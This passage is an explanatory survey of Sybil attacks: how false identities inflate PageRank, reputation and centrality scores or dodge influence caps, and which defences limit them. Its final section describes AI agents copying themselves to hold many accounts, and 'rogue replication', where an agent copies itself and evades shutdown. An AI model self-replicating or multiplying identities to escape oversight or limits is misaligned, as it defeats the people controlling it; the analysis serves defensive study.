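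An actor that wants to look weak can find a useful split more easily than one that wants a larger payout, because splits that lower the Shapley–Shubik total were usually the majority in the random games. Deciding whether a given split lowers the total is in theory as hard as deciding whether a merger raises it, because a merger is a split in reverse, but a few random attempts would often be enough to find a split that works.

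An actor can evade a cap on the weight of each identity without searching for a split, because any division of its holding into small enough parts works.

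## How do false identities distort reputation and network measures?

A player who splits in a weighted voting game can only divide the votes it already has. On a network, someone who opens a new account can also create new evidence by using it to rate or link to their other accounts.

Reputation and centrality scores are both computed from a network of nodes and links. The nodes may be web pages, sellers or user accounts, and a link may be a hyperlink, a good rating or a record of work done. A reputation score estimates how far others should trust a node, and a centrality score estimates how important its position is. The simplest score counts incoming links, so an attacker with ten false accounts can add ten links in minutes. More complex scores weight each link by the score of the node it comes from, so a link from a low-scoring account adds little. This weighting makes false accounts less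 useful, but the attacker can still gain from them.

### Ten false pages

PageRank, which Google's founders designed to order search results, is the best-known score of this kind. Imagine a reader who clicks on a random link with probability 0.85 (the damping factor) and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from all N pages. A page's PageRank is the share of time that this reader spends on it in the long run:

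PR(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × the sum, over all pages u that link to v, of PR(u)/L(u),

where L(u) is the number of links on page u. The scores of all pages add up to 1, so the average is 1/N. A page with no incoming links gets only the first term, 0.15/N.

Suppose the owner of such a page creates ten false pages. The main page links to each of them, each of them links back, and none of the eleven links anywhere else. Let x be the score of the main page and y the score of each false page. The main page receives everything the ten false pages pass on, and each false page receives a tenth of what the main page passes on:

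x = 0.15/N + 0.85 × 10y

y = 0.15/N + 0.85 × x/10

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1.425/N + 0.7225x, so x = 1.425/(0.2775N), or about 5.14/N. Each false page has about 0.59/N. N now includes the false pages, but this makes little difference in a large network. If the network started with 1,000 pages, the main page's score rises from 0.00015 to 0.00508, a factor of 34.

The rise has two causes. The reader may land on any false page after a random jump, so each one adds its own 0.15/N to the group. The reader can also leave the group only by another random jump, and until then keeps returning to the main page. Together the eleven pages have 11/N, the same as eleven average pages, although no outside page links to them.

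With k false pages, the same equations give

x = (1 + 0.85k)/(1.85N).

An owner who wants a hundred times the average score needs 217 false pages. As the number of false pages grows without limit, they make up nearly all of the network, and the main page's share of the total score approaches 0.85/1.85, or 46 per cent. In a 2006 paper on PageRank, the computer scientists Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman derived limits on how far a page can climb in the ranking with a given number of false pages.

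One repair is to stop the random jumps from landing on false pages. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) gives every member of a file-sharing network a single trust value based on its upload history. Its random walk restarts only at members that the designers trust in advance, so creating a false account no longer adds any score.

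The trap still works, though. Suppose genuine links give an attacker a score of e, and the attacker links only to one false account, which links only back. If no random jumps land on either account, the attacker's score is x = e + 0.85y and the false account's is y = 0.85x, so x = e/0.2775. The one false account gives the attacker 3.6 times the score it would have if its links led to accounts that never led back.

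Sheldon (2010), in *Manipulation of PageRank and Collective Hidden Markov Models*, scores a page by how long a random walk takes to reach it for the first time. A page's own links affect the walk only after it arrives, so the page cannot improve its score by changing them. False pages can still raise its score if the walk sometimes starts on one of them, which is a reason to start every walk from a trusted page.

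### Copying the whole network

PageRank in its original form treats all nodes alike, and Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score with this property can be safe. In their model, an attacker replaces its node with several identities. It can divide its links with other nodes among these identities in any way, and it can add any links between them. They define two kinds of safety:

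- A score is value-Sybilproof if none of the attacker's identities can ever score higher than the attacker did under one name.
- A score is rank-Sybilproof if none of the attacker's identities can ever catch up with a node that used to rank above the attacker.

A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the nodes doesn't change their scores. By the theorem, a symmetric score can be rank-Sybilproof only if it always gives every node the same value.

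The proof uses a copy of the network. Suppose a network has 50 accounts, with Maria ranked first and the attacker 30th. The attacker creates 50 false accounts, one for each existing account, and links them to each other in the same pattern as the originals. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping each account's name with its copy's would leave the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric score must give Maria's copy the same value as Maria. The attacker owns that copy and so shares first place.

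Loiseau's (2016) lecture notes in *Network Economics* include a stronger theorem, that no symmetric score is rank-Sybilproof even against attackers who can add only one extra node. So the problem remains even though a real attacker would rarely know every link in a large network, let alone copy them all.

The argument fails if the score starts from a node that the attacker doesn't control. The trusted node is in one half of the doubled network and its copy is in the other, but scores start only from the original. Swapping the names would therefore change the scores, and Maria's copy no longer has to have the same score as Maria. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, draws the same conclusion for online markets and calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a Sybilproof system. In a personalised system, each user is the trusted node for their own list of scores.

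Personalised scores make power harder to measure because they depend on who is asking, so there is no single number to compare with a limit. A regulator could pick one trusted node for everyone, but whoever picks it would have considerable influence over the results.

### Scores that start from a trusted node

Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which scores computed from paths that start at a trusted node are safe from false identities. Roughly, the conditions are that neither lengthening a path nor dividing it among several identities can raise its value.

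Maximum flow meets these conditions. It treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the rating, and a node's score is the most that could flow to it from the trusted node. Suppose a trusted account T gives A a rating of 10 and B a rating of 6. A gives the attacker X a rating of 3, and B gives X a rating of 2. X's score is 5, because everything that reaches X has to pass through the ratings of 3 and 2.

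X now creates twenty false accounts that each give it a rating of 1,000. Its score stays at 5 because the false accounts can send X only what has already come through the same two pipes. Splitting the genuine ratings doesn't help either. If A's rating goes to one identity and B's to another, the identities score 3 and 2, or 5 each if they rate each other highly. No identity can score more than 5 under any arrangement, so maximum flow is value-Sybilproof.

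It isn't rank-Sybilproof, because an attacker can pull down somebody above it. Suppose T gives X a rating of 5 and gives another account, W, a rating of 2. X also gives W a rating of 5. The scores are 5 for X and 7 for W, since W gets five units through X. If X splits into one identity that holds T's rating and another that gives W its rating, with no link between the two, nothing reaches W through X any more. W drops to 2, and the first identity still has 5. (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call maximum flow rank-Sybilproof as well as value-Sybilproof. This example shows that it is not, and Loiseau also lists it as only value-Sybilproof.)

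PathRank, which scores each node by its shortest path from the trusted node, is safe in both senses. X can lower W's score only if W's shortest path runs through X, in which case W is further from the trusted node and already ranks below X.

### One score, twenty-one accounts

Both definitions compare the attacker's old score with the score of its best identity. They don't limit how many identities can have that score.

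In the maximum-flow example, X can also give each of its twenty false accounts a rating of 1,000. Each false account then has a score of 5, the same as X, because the five units can flow through X to any one of them. The combined score of X and its false accounts rises from 5 to 105, even though the score is value-Sybilproof. If a platform lets every account with a score of at least 4 vote, post offers or download a file, X has twenty-one permissions instead of one.

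The flow calculation goes wrong here because it uses the same five units twenty-one times. If the platform calculated a single flow to all the accounts at once, the accounts would have to share the five units, and only one of X's accounts could receive 4.

PathRank has the same weakness. If X is three steps from the trusted node, it can link to any number of false accounts, each four steps from that node. If strong ratings count as shorter steps, the false accounts can be almost as close as X.

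A score based on a random walk does better, provided that it counts only whether the walk reaches a node before stopping. Suppose the walk stops with probability α at each step, and that it can reach the false accounts only through X. After it reaches X, each further step can take it to at most one new account. Added together, the false accounts therefore score at most

(1 − α) + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)³ + ... = (1 − α)/α

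times as much as X does, however X arranges them. For α = 0.15 this is 5.67. With a threshold of half X's score, at most eleven false accounts can pass. If X arranges them in a simple chain, their scores are 85, 72, 61, 52 and 44 per cent of its own, and four pass.

### Limiting the combined score

Research on file sharing has dealt with the combined score most directly, because an attacker's gain there adds up across its accounts. Members of file-sharing networks upload files to each other and prefer to serve those who have contributed. An attacker can do a little honest work, create false accounts that claim to have worked for the attacker, and use those claims to download files through each account.

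In 2011 Sven Seuken and David Parkes published a proof that a wide class of scoring systems cannot prevent manipulation through false identities. Stannat and colleagues set out the proof's three assumptions. First, the scores a given member sees don't depend on other members' names. Second, an account with no links doesn't affect anyone's score. Third, anyone linked to that member by a chain of reported work gets a score above zero.

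If the attacker has done some honest work for the member, a genuine newcomer who then worked for the attacker would get a positive score and perhaps some downloads. The attacker can create a false account and report that it did the same work. By the first assumption, the false account gets the same score and so the same downloads. Seuken and Parkes counted this attack as taking no work, because the false account had done none, which made the rate of return infinite.

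Stannat and colleagues object that the attack needs the attacker's honest work, which should therefore count as part of what the attacker puts in, and report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them. If the work is counted, one false account gives only a finite return. To get an unlimited return, the attacker must be able to add accounts without lowering the scores of its existing ones. They prove that this is possible under any scoring system that meets the first two assumptions and in which a second account behind the attacker never reduces the score of the first.

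To measure the gain in score, they divide the combined score of all the attacker's accounts by the score the accounts would have if merged into one. In the maximum-flow example, the merged account would score 5. With k false accounts, the combined score is 5(k + 1), so the ratio is k + 1 and has no upper limit.

The same paper proves that the ratio stays finite under a set of conditions, of which two are the most important. First, any number of accounts placed side by side behind the attacker must together score no more than one of them would alone. Second, if the attacker places accounts in a chain, the sum of their scores must approach a finite limit as the chain grows. Many scores based on random walks meet both conditions.

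This protection also penalizes honest people. If a long-standing member introduces ten colleagues who know nobody else, the network looks the same as it would if an attacker had created ten false accounts, so the ten colleagues must share the score that one of them would have had alone.

A limit on an actor's combined score is useful when a permission requires a minimum score. If the actor's identities can have at most 15 points between them and the threshold is 4, no more than three can pass. The limit is less useful when members serve whoever has the highest score. In personalised PageRank, where walks restart at the member who is asking, all scores together never exceed 1, but Stannat and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker can still obtain unlimited work by trapping the walk between two accounts.

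*MeritRank* (2022) finds that personalised PageRank, hitting time and maximum flow are all vulnerable to Sybil attacks as it defines them, and it aims to limit the gain from such attacks instead of preventing them. According to *Web3Recommend* (2023), the method ends each random walk with probability α at every step, which limits the value of long chains of false accounts. The method also lowers the scores of nodes that the walk reaches mostly through a single other node, because false accounts may be connected to the network through an attacker in this way. The method's designers tested it on interaction records from MakerDAO, an organisation whose members jointly run a digital currency, and found that it kept the gain within bounds.

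A higher α limits what false accounts can collect, but it also leaves distant honest accounts with very little score. By the formula above, when α rises from 0.15 to 0.5, the most that false accounts can collect falls from 5.67 times the attacker's own score to an amount equal to that score. The chance that a walk survives three steps also falls, from 61 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

### How much accuracy does resistance cost?

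Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, treat this trade-off as a game between a search engine and spammers. They measure a ranking by its spam resistance and by its distortion, which is roughly how far the protection moves the scores of honest pages. They find that the well-known rankings, including the original PageRank, do badly on at least one measure. A variant that calculates personalised PageRank from several trusted pages and keeps each page's lowest score does well on both. A spammer then needs good links near every trusted page to score highly.

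*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system that still works when a large majority of users are malicious.

The most detailed figures on the cost of an attack come from a market where software agents buy online services from each other, usually for about a cent. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million of these payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days in 2026. Their method recommends new providers to a buyer based on who has paid whom.

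Suppose a buyer has paid $10 to a provider P, and an attacker wants to promote its own provider, Z. The attacker creates a false buyer that pays $3 to P and a large sum to Z. The payment to Z costs almost nothing, since the attacker is paying itself, but the attacker loses the $3. The method calculates the maximum flow from the buyer through P and P's other customers to Z, which is $3. If the attacker instead uses 300 false buyers who pay P a cent each, the flow is still $3. In general, Z's rating cannot exceed what the attacker has paid providers it doesn't own, however many false buyers it creates.

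Ramji and colleagues tested several ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider they had never used. They checked how often each rating put that provider first, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider at the top of every buyer's list, or in the top ten. The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

| Rating | Put the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top ten |
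|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Amount spent by those customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Plain maximum flow resists attack but predicts poorly what buyers want. It cannot exceed what the buyer has spent, so many providers tie at that limit, and ties occurred for 78 per cent of buyers. The amplified version lets several customers draw on the same payment by the buyer, so agreement among customers counts for more. It predicts about as well as counting shared customers does, but reaching first place costs an attacker 23 times as much.

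These results are encouraging because they suggest that resisting false buyers need not reduce accuracy much. The sums are small, though, because the market is small. An attacker could take first place with the largest single buyer for $291, or 2.3 per cent of what that buyer had spent. The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has ever paid the provider it is promoting. An attacker could break both assumptions by first selling a cheap, genuine service.

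The limit also applies to each provider separately. The false buyer that paid $3 to P can make large payments to Z and to ten more of the attacker's providers, at about two cents per payment in network fees. Each of the eleven then has a rating of $3. Adding false buyers does not change the rating, but an attacker can fill the top of the list with false providers for little more than the cost of placing one there. Ramji and colleagues do not test this, but it follows from their formula. It is the same problem as the twenty-one accounts with a score of 5.

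### Splitting to look less important

An actor that faces a cap on influence wants a low score, and the definitions of Sybilproof don't prevent it from using false identities to get one, because they only rule out increases. In the maximum-flow example, X's score of 5 exceeded a cap of 4. If X deals with A under one name and with B under another, and the two accounts don't rate each other, they score 3 and 2, both under the cap.

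Somebody looking for powerful intermediaries might use betweenness centrality, which counts the pairs of other nodes whose shortest connection runs through a given node. If a pair has several equally short connections, each counts as a fraction. False identities can raise or lower a node's score.

An actor can raise its betweenness by adding false accounts that link only to itself. Suppose an actor is linked to just one member of a connected network of 100 others. None of the shortest paths between those members run through the actor, so its betweenness is 0. If it adds ten false accounts, all 1,000 paths between the false accounts and the members run through it, as do the 45 paths among the false accounts. It now lies between 17 per cent of all pairs of other nodes, although no genuine member needs it to reach another.

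A real intermediary can lower its score by setting up several accounts side by side. Suppose two groups of 50 people can reach each other only through one broker, who has a single contact in each group. The broker connects all 2,500 pairs of people from different groups, which is 51 per cent of all pairs. If the broker opens ten accounts and links each one to both contacts, each of those 2,500 pairs has ten equally short connections, and each account gets a tenth of the credit, equivalent to 250 pairs. That is 4 per cent of the pairs in the enlarged network, so all ten accounts would comply with a cap of 5 per cent, even though the two groups still cannot reach each other without the broker.

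## What limits how many identities one actor can hold?

The broker in the last example can evade the cap only if the network accepts all ten of its accounts as separate members. An authority that checks each applicant, as a passport office does, could prevent this. Many online systems have no such authority, and Douceur's 2002 paper on the Sybil attack shows how little they can find out without one about whether accounts belong to different actors.

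### Tests of what an identity can do

Douceur makes assumptions that favour the defender. Participants communicate only through a shared channel that delivers every message to everyone within a fixed time, so nobody can block anybody else. They can all use unbreakable encryption, so nobody can steal an identity. Each honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present any number. Douceur excludes direct physical links between participants, because a private cable would itself identify the machine at the other end.

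An honest member of this network has to decide which identities to accept. Its only direct evidence that two identities belong to different participants is that they can do something together that one participant could not do alone. Douceur describes three tests of this kind:

- Communication: ask for replies and accept only those that arrive within a short time.
- Storage: send each identity a large amount of unique data that it cannot compress, and later ask for excerpts.
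- Computation: send each identity a different puzzle that takes a lot of trial and error to solve but is easy to check.

If the weakest honest participant must be able to pass a test that measures resources, the test cannot demand more than that participant has. An attacker with ten times as much can therefore pass ten times and hold ten identities.

In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) report that the largest miner in one group of Bitcoin miners had over 130 million times the computing power of the smallest and over 15,000 times that of the median. If each identity required solving a puzzle that the median miner could only just solve, half of the group would be excluded, but the largest miner could still hold more than 15,000 identities.

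Even this limit holds only if the member tests all identities at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use its whole computer to get one identity accepted, then reuse the computer for each new identity indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception, because the member can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data. But then honest participants have to fill most of their disks with test data for as long as they belong to the network.

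A member could save effort by also accepting identities that others vouch for. Suppose it requires ten accepted identities to vouch for each new one. An attacker with eleven times the minimum resources can get ten identities accepted directly, and those ten can then vouch for any number of others.

Vouching also fails if members test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 10,000 honest members, each testing on their own schedule, and a newcomer needs 100 vouchers. The attacker divides the members into 100 groups of 100 and presents a different identity to each group, using the same computer each time. Every identity gets its 100 vouchers, so even an attacker with minimal resources gets 100 identities. A system designed to tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest would then tolerate only one dishonest participant in 300.

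Without an authority, a system needs participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and a rule requiring more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. He adds that some systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies members by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign those addresses, and it can lose its protection if they change how they assign them.

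### Influence in proportion to resources

Bitcoin avoids the problem by tying influence to computing power instead of the number of identities. Under its proof-of-work system, a miner's chance of adding the next block of transactions is proportional to its computing power, so a miner with 5 per cent of the power has a 5 per cent chance whether it uses one name or a thousand. Proof of stake ties influence to the amount of currency each participant puts up. An attacker can't gain influence under either system by inventing participants, but nobody can tell from a list of miners whether a thousand small ones belong to a thousand owners or to one.

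Kwon and colleagues studied whether such a system could ever spread power evenly among its owners. They count a system as successful if at least m owners take part and the most powerful of them has at most 1 + ε times the power of the owner at a chosen percentile. If that percentile is the lowest and ε is 0, all participating owners have equal power.

The answer depends on the Sybil cost, which is the extra amount one owner pays to run several nodes, compared with what several owners would pay to run one each. Most expenses are not Sybil costs. If registering a node costs $100, ten nodes cost $1,000 whether they have one owner or ten. A Sybil cost would have to make a node more expensive for someone who already has one, and the system can charge it only if it knows who owns each node.

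Equality is possible if the Sybil cost is large enough. Suppose each node's expected reward is proportional to the square root of its computing power. A node with 100 units then earns only ten times as much as a node with one unit. If owners reinvest their profits, small nodes grow proportionally faster than large ones, and the gap closes.

Without a Sybil cost, the large owner splits its 100 units among 100 nodes and earns 100 times as much as the small owner. The designer could discourage splitting by cutting rewards as the number of nodes grows, but then owners would gain by pooling their power in fewer nodes. As with the payments to miners discussed earlier, only proportional rewards remove both incentives. Under proportional rewards, large and small owners grow at the same average rate, so the gap between them can close only by chance.

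Kwon and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the chance that a smaller owner catches up with the largest by luck. If the smaller owner starts with a ten-thousandth of the largest owner's power, and no owner can gain more in one round than a tenth of what the largest started with, the chance that the two ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000. In Bitcoin the possible gain per round was less than a thousandth, which makes equality even less likely. The "impossibility" in the paper's title therefore means a very low probability, in a model where all owners maximise profit and reinvest at the same rate.

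Some currencies use delegated proof of stake, in which holders elect a fixed number of block producers, such as 21 for EOS. One owner may be behind several of these producers, even though they look like equal members of a council. Among the 100 largest cryptocurrencies in September 2018, Kwon and colleagues found eleven of this type. Four had a partial Sybil cost, which owners could avoid by pretending that their nodes belonged to different people, and the other seven had none.

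### Making newcomers pay

Another defence is to discourage extra identities by charging an entry fee for each new name or treating it worse for a period. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this burdens honest newcomers.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. When names are permanent, players can punish cheats, and nearly everyone cooperates. When new names are free, a cheat can return under a new name and look like an honest newcomer.

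The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, even though they sometimes cheat and keep their good reputations. The newcomer's losses have to be large enough that starting again under a new identity is not worth it.

Take α = 0.1, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average, and assume that there are many players and very few mistakes. An established player who cheats another gains 1 point, and has a 90 per cent chance of still being in the game for the next round. Let q be the probability that established players collect dues when they meet a newcomer. A newcomer meets an established player 90 per cent of the time, and paying dues costs it 2 points. An established player meets a newcomer 10 per cent of the time, and collecting dues gains it 1 point. Being a newcomer is therefore worse by

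0.9 × 2q + 0.1 × q = 1.9q.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when 0.9 × 1.9q = 1, which gives q = 0.585. An honest newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 points in its first round, whereas it would gain 1 point if names were permanent. In general, q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)], and the average payoff across all players falls by α/(2 − α).

| Average stay | Chance that an established player collects dues | Fall in average payoff |
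|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 5.3% |
| 5 rounds | 69% | 11.1% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Under one alternative, players trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round. Newcomers would still be distrusted almost every time, because in a large population somebody nearly always cheats, if only by accident.

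An entry fee avoids the mistreatment but works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of the paper's examples, a point is worth one unit of money to a poor player and 100 units to a rich one. With α = 0.1, the fee must be at least 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating and re-entering. A poor player expects to earn only about 10 points over its whole time in the game, so it would pay at most 10 units to join, which is worth only a tenth of a point to a rich player.

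The model covers players who discard a bad name and use only one name at a time. An actor that wants ten names at once would pay the fee or the dues ten times. This deters splitting if the benefit is small, but ten entry fees may be trivial for an investor evading a limit on control of a company. The investor may also pay some of the dues to itself if its accounts can deal with each other.

### Counting links to honest people

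Friendships are harder to create than accounts, and several defences use this fact. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed the first widely known one, and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) improved it. Both start from a social network in which a link means that two people trust each other in real life. An attacker can create any number of false accounts and link them to each other, but each link to an honest person, which Yu and colleagues call an attack edge, requires that person's trust.

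The second assumption is that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", which means that if somebody follows links at random, where they are soon depends almost not at all on where they started. In a network of a million people, this should take only ten or twenty steps. If the assumption holds, no large group of honest people is connected to the rest by only a few links, so a large group connected that way is suspicious.

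In SybilGuard, every member fixes a random rule that pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one, and routes always follow these pairings. Each account follows one long route and registers with the members along it. An honest member accepts another account if their routes cross and the account has registered at the crossing point. The routes of two honest members very probably cross, because both pass through the same well-connected region.

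False accounts must send their routes through an attack edge to reach that region. After two routes cross the same edge in the same direction, they follow the same path and can differ only in how many steps they have left. If routes are 2,000 steps long, fewer than 2,000 different routes can emerge from one attack edge. Each route has room for one registration, so honest members accept fewer than 2,000 false accounts per attack edge, even if the attacker has created a billion.

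SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones and limits how many accounts each can admit. The table shows simulation results for a network with a million honest members.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which there is no guarantee | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for false accounts to outnumber honest ones | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

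This protects well against an attacker who needs to outvote a million people, but not against the investor with 40 per cent of a company's stock, who needs only eight accounts to comply with a 5 per cent cap. On the SybilLimit figures, the investor could get all eight accepted through a friendship with one honest user.

Later research cast doubt on both assumptions. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods, and found that all four in effect pick out the close-knit community around a trusted member. Honest people in other communities then look much like false accounts. In one experiment, the researchers gradually rewired a network of 512 honest accounts into two communities, without changing the number of links, and then attached 256 false accounts through 40 links. As the communities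 became more separate, the accuracy of all four methods fell close to that of random guessing. Tests on eight real networks showed the same pattern.

Attackers can also choose whom to befriend. When Viswanath and colleagues placed the links between false and honest accounts close to the trusted member in a Facebook network of graduate students, the methods did worse than chance, ranking false accounts above honest ones.

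Alvisi, Clement and colleagues report in *SoK* that many social networks mix too slowly for SybilLimit unless the operator first removes members with fewer than five links, repeating this until everyone left has at least five. In their data, this removed 36 per cent of a Facebook network and 86 per cent of a network of Wikipedia editors. The defence therefore excludes many honest people who have few contacts.

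### False accounts that make real friends

The assumption about attack edges failed on RenRen, a Chinese social network. According to Alvisi and colleagues, researchers there found isolated false accounts that each had many honest friends, rather than large clusters of false accounts behind a few links. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this attack on Facebook data and measured how often five methods ranked a random honest account above a random false one. SybilLimit scored 0.45, SybilGuard 0.44 and the other three between 0.34 and 0.49, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

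Two simple checks worked much better on RenRen. The false accounts sent friend requests to strangers, who often refused, and the strangers who accepted seldom knew each other. A rule that flagged accounts with an acceptance rate below 50 per cent and almost no friendships among their friends caught more than 98 per cent of the false accounts. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest accounts, but that could still be several thousand people per million members.

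An attacker can get around the first check by having its accounts befriend each other. Suppose strangers accept one request in ten. An account that sends 100 requests to strangers gets 10 acceptances. To raise its acceptance rate to 50 per cent, it needs 80 more requests accepted by false accounts (90 out of 180). It then has eight false friends for every honest one, though Alvisi and colleagues give the ratio as seven to one. These friendships make the false accounts more like the clusters that SybilLimit can detect, which is why Alvisi and colleagues recommend using several defences together.

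The combination depends heavily on how often strangers accept friend requests. If they accept four in ten, the account needs only 20 acceptances from false accounts, or one false friend for every two honest ones. If they accept half, it needs none. Attackers can probably get higher rates with language models, which can give each account a plausible history and keep up a separate conversation with each target. Attackers can also use them to direct requests at people who know each other, which would defeat the second check. The RenRen figures come from attackers without such tools, so they are a poor guide to how well the same checks would work now.

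Basic obstacles to opening an account were cheap to overcome even before language models. Many sites ask new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2013, Alvisi and colleagues put the cost of beating one at a fraction of a cent, or less than $10 per thousand. Yu and colleagues had already noted that an attacker can repost the puzzles on its own website and have visitors solve them without pay.

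Detection is also limited because, as Viswanath and colleagues point out, many people have several accounts for good reasons, such as keeping work separate from family. Even with better software, a site that finds two accounts with one owner would still have to decide whether the owner is using them to get something they could not get with one.

### One identity per person

A system could instead issue exactly one identity to each human. People now call this proof of personhood, and the resulting certificate a personhood credential. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick described a version called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, which does not reveal who is behind a name.

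The scheme needs an intermediary that knows people's real identities. An applicant creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it by multiplying it by a random number, and submits it under their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the disguised key without being able to read it. The applicant then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the new key. The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. The applicant should wait a while before using it, because an identifier that appears minutes after a request is easy to match with the person who made the request.

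In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without fees or dues. A cheat cannot come back under a second identifier, so established players have no reason to distrust newcomers with an identifier. People can also have separate identifiers in different settings, such as a patients' forum and a marketplace, so that nobody can connect the two.

The scheme excludes anyone who cannot prove their real identity to the intermediary. If someone loses their key, the intermediary cannot cancel the old identifier, because it never learned which identifier was theirs. It must either refuse a replacement or risk giving the person a second identity.

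Ford and Strauss (2008) suggested replacing the check of official identity with "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each person who attends in person gets one online persona. These parties come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because each person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time. The parties would have to take place at the same time, or one person could attend several, just as an attacker can use one computer for one test after another. People who cannot travel, or who do not want others to see them there, would not get a persona.

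Even a perfect credential shows only that someone obtained it and has no other. It does not show who controls the account. The investor with 40 per cent of the stock can recruit seven people with valid credentials, put 5 per cent in each name, keep 5 per cent, and tell them how to vote. All eight accounts would pass every personhood check, because a different real person holds each one.

Mining pools show that people hand over control in this way when it pays. Pool members own their computers but let an operator decide what goes into each block, so Kwon and colleagues count the whole pool's power as the operator's. Giving every miner a credential would confirm that the members are different people but would not change the operator's power.

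Credentials make identities harder to get, because an actor needs another person's cooperation for each one instead of just solving a puzzle. A million false accounts would then be very expensive, but eight would not. People would be more reluctant to rent out a credential if they could lose access everywhere for its misuse. But that requires one identifier for all settings, or some way to link the separate ones, and either would give up the privacy that Friedman and Resnick's design protects.

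## What changes when the actor is an AI system that can copy itself?

Human accomplices are hard to recruit in large numbers, but an AI system doesn't need them. Whoever runs it can start another copy, and each copy can hold an account, keep up its own conversations and make its own payments.

The systems discussed here are AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat.

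### Copies instead of accomplices

In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of how AI agents use blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that proof of personhood does not carry over to the agents. Such proofs rest on a person's body or social ties. An agent has no body, and anyone with access to the software can duplicate its abilities at almost no cost. A pseudonym party, which relies on each person being in only one place at a time, would not work for programs that can run on any number of computers at once.

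Each running copy needs computing power, so Douceur's simultaneous puzzles would still limit how many copies can respond at the same moment. But one copy can log in to a hundred accounts in turn, and most votes and ratings allow hours or days to respond.

Copies may also be easier to coordinate than people. A relative who holds shares for an investor may sell them, ask for more money or talk to a regulator. Copies of one model with the same instructions have less reason to disobey. They may still act differently, because, as Xia and colleagues point out, two honest machines running the same model can produce different outputs when word choice is partly random and computer arithmetic varies slightly. A controller who needs eight identical votes therefore still has to tell the copies how to vote, but can do so with one message. The shared design is also a weakness, since a hidden instruction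 that hijacks one copy will probably work on the others.

In the cases so far, a person or firm has controlled the copies. Reid and colleagues also consider "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The unauthorised copies keep running after the original task has ended. Others may still trace their actions to the organisation that deployed the original, although nobody there decides what they do. The controller would be the AI system itself. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting spending and the number of copies, and using less capable models, but they think deployers can reduce this risk only to a limited extent.

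### What counts as one AI agent?

A limit on each agent's power needs a rule for telling one agent from two. Suppose Ann has ten accounts and operates them with two running copies of a language model, both using the same program. Ben has one account and runs one copy of the same model with his own program.

| Unit counted | Number | How Ann could change the count without changing what she controls |
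|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 11 | Open another account |
| Running copies | 3 | Rent another computer |
| Programs | 2 | Alter a line in one copy |
| Registered owners | 2 | Put some accounts in a friend's name |
| Models | 1 | Switch one copy to another model |

Counting owners works best for a limit on power, because Ann needs somebody's help to change the number. Counting models has the opposite fault from counting accounts, since it treats Ann and Ben as one actor even if they are rivals.

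Xia and colleagues define an agent formally by its identifier, cryptographic keys, declared abilities, model and degree of autonomy. They require that no two agents share an identifier, but one operator can meet this requirement while running a thousand copies, each with its own identifier. They call this the harder half of the problem and list preventing it as an open problem. They suggest that uniqueness might rest on a fingerprint of the model, a statement by the operator or a deposit of money. A deposit would work like proof of stake, so a rich operator could still afford many agents.

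The same survey proposes a cap on the voting power of all AI agents together. It is meant for DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. If w(a) is the voting weight of participant a, the cap is

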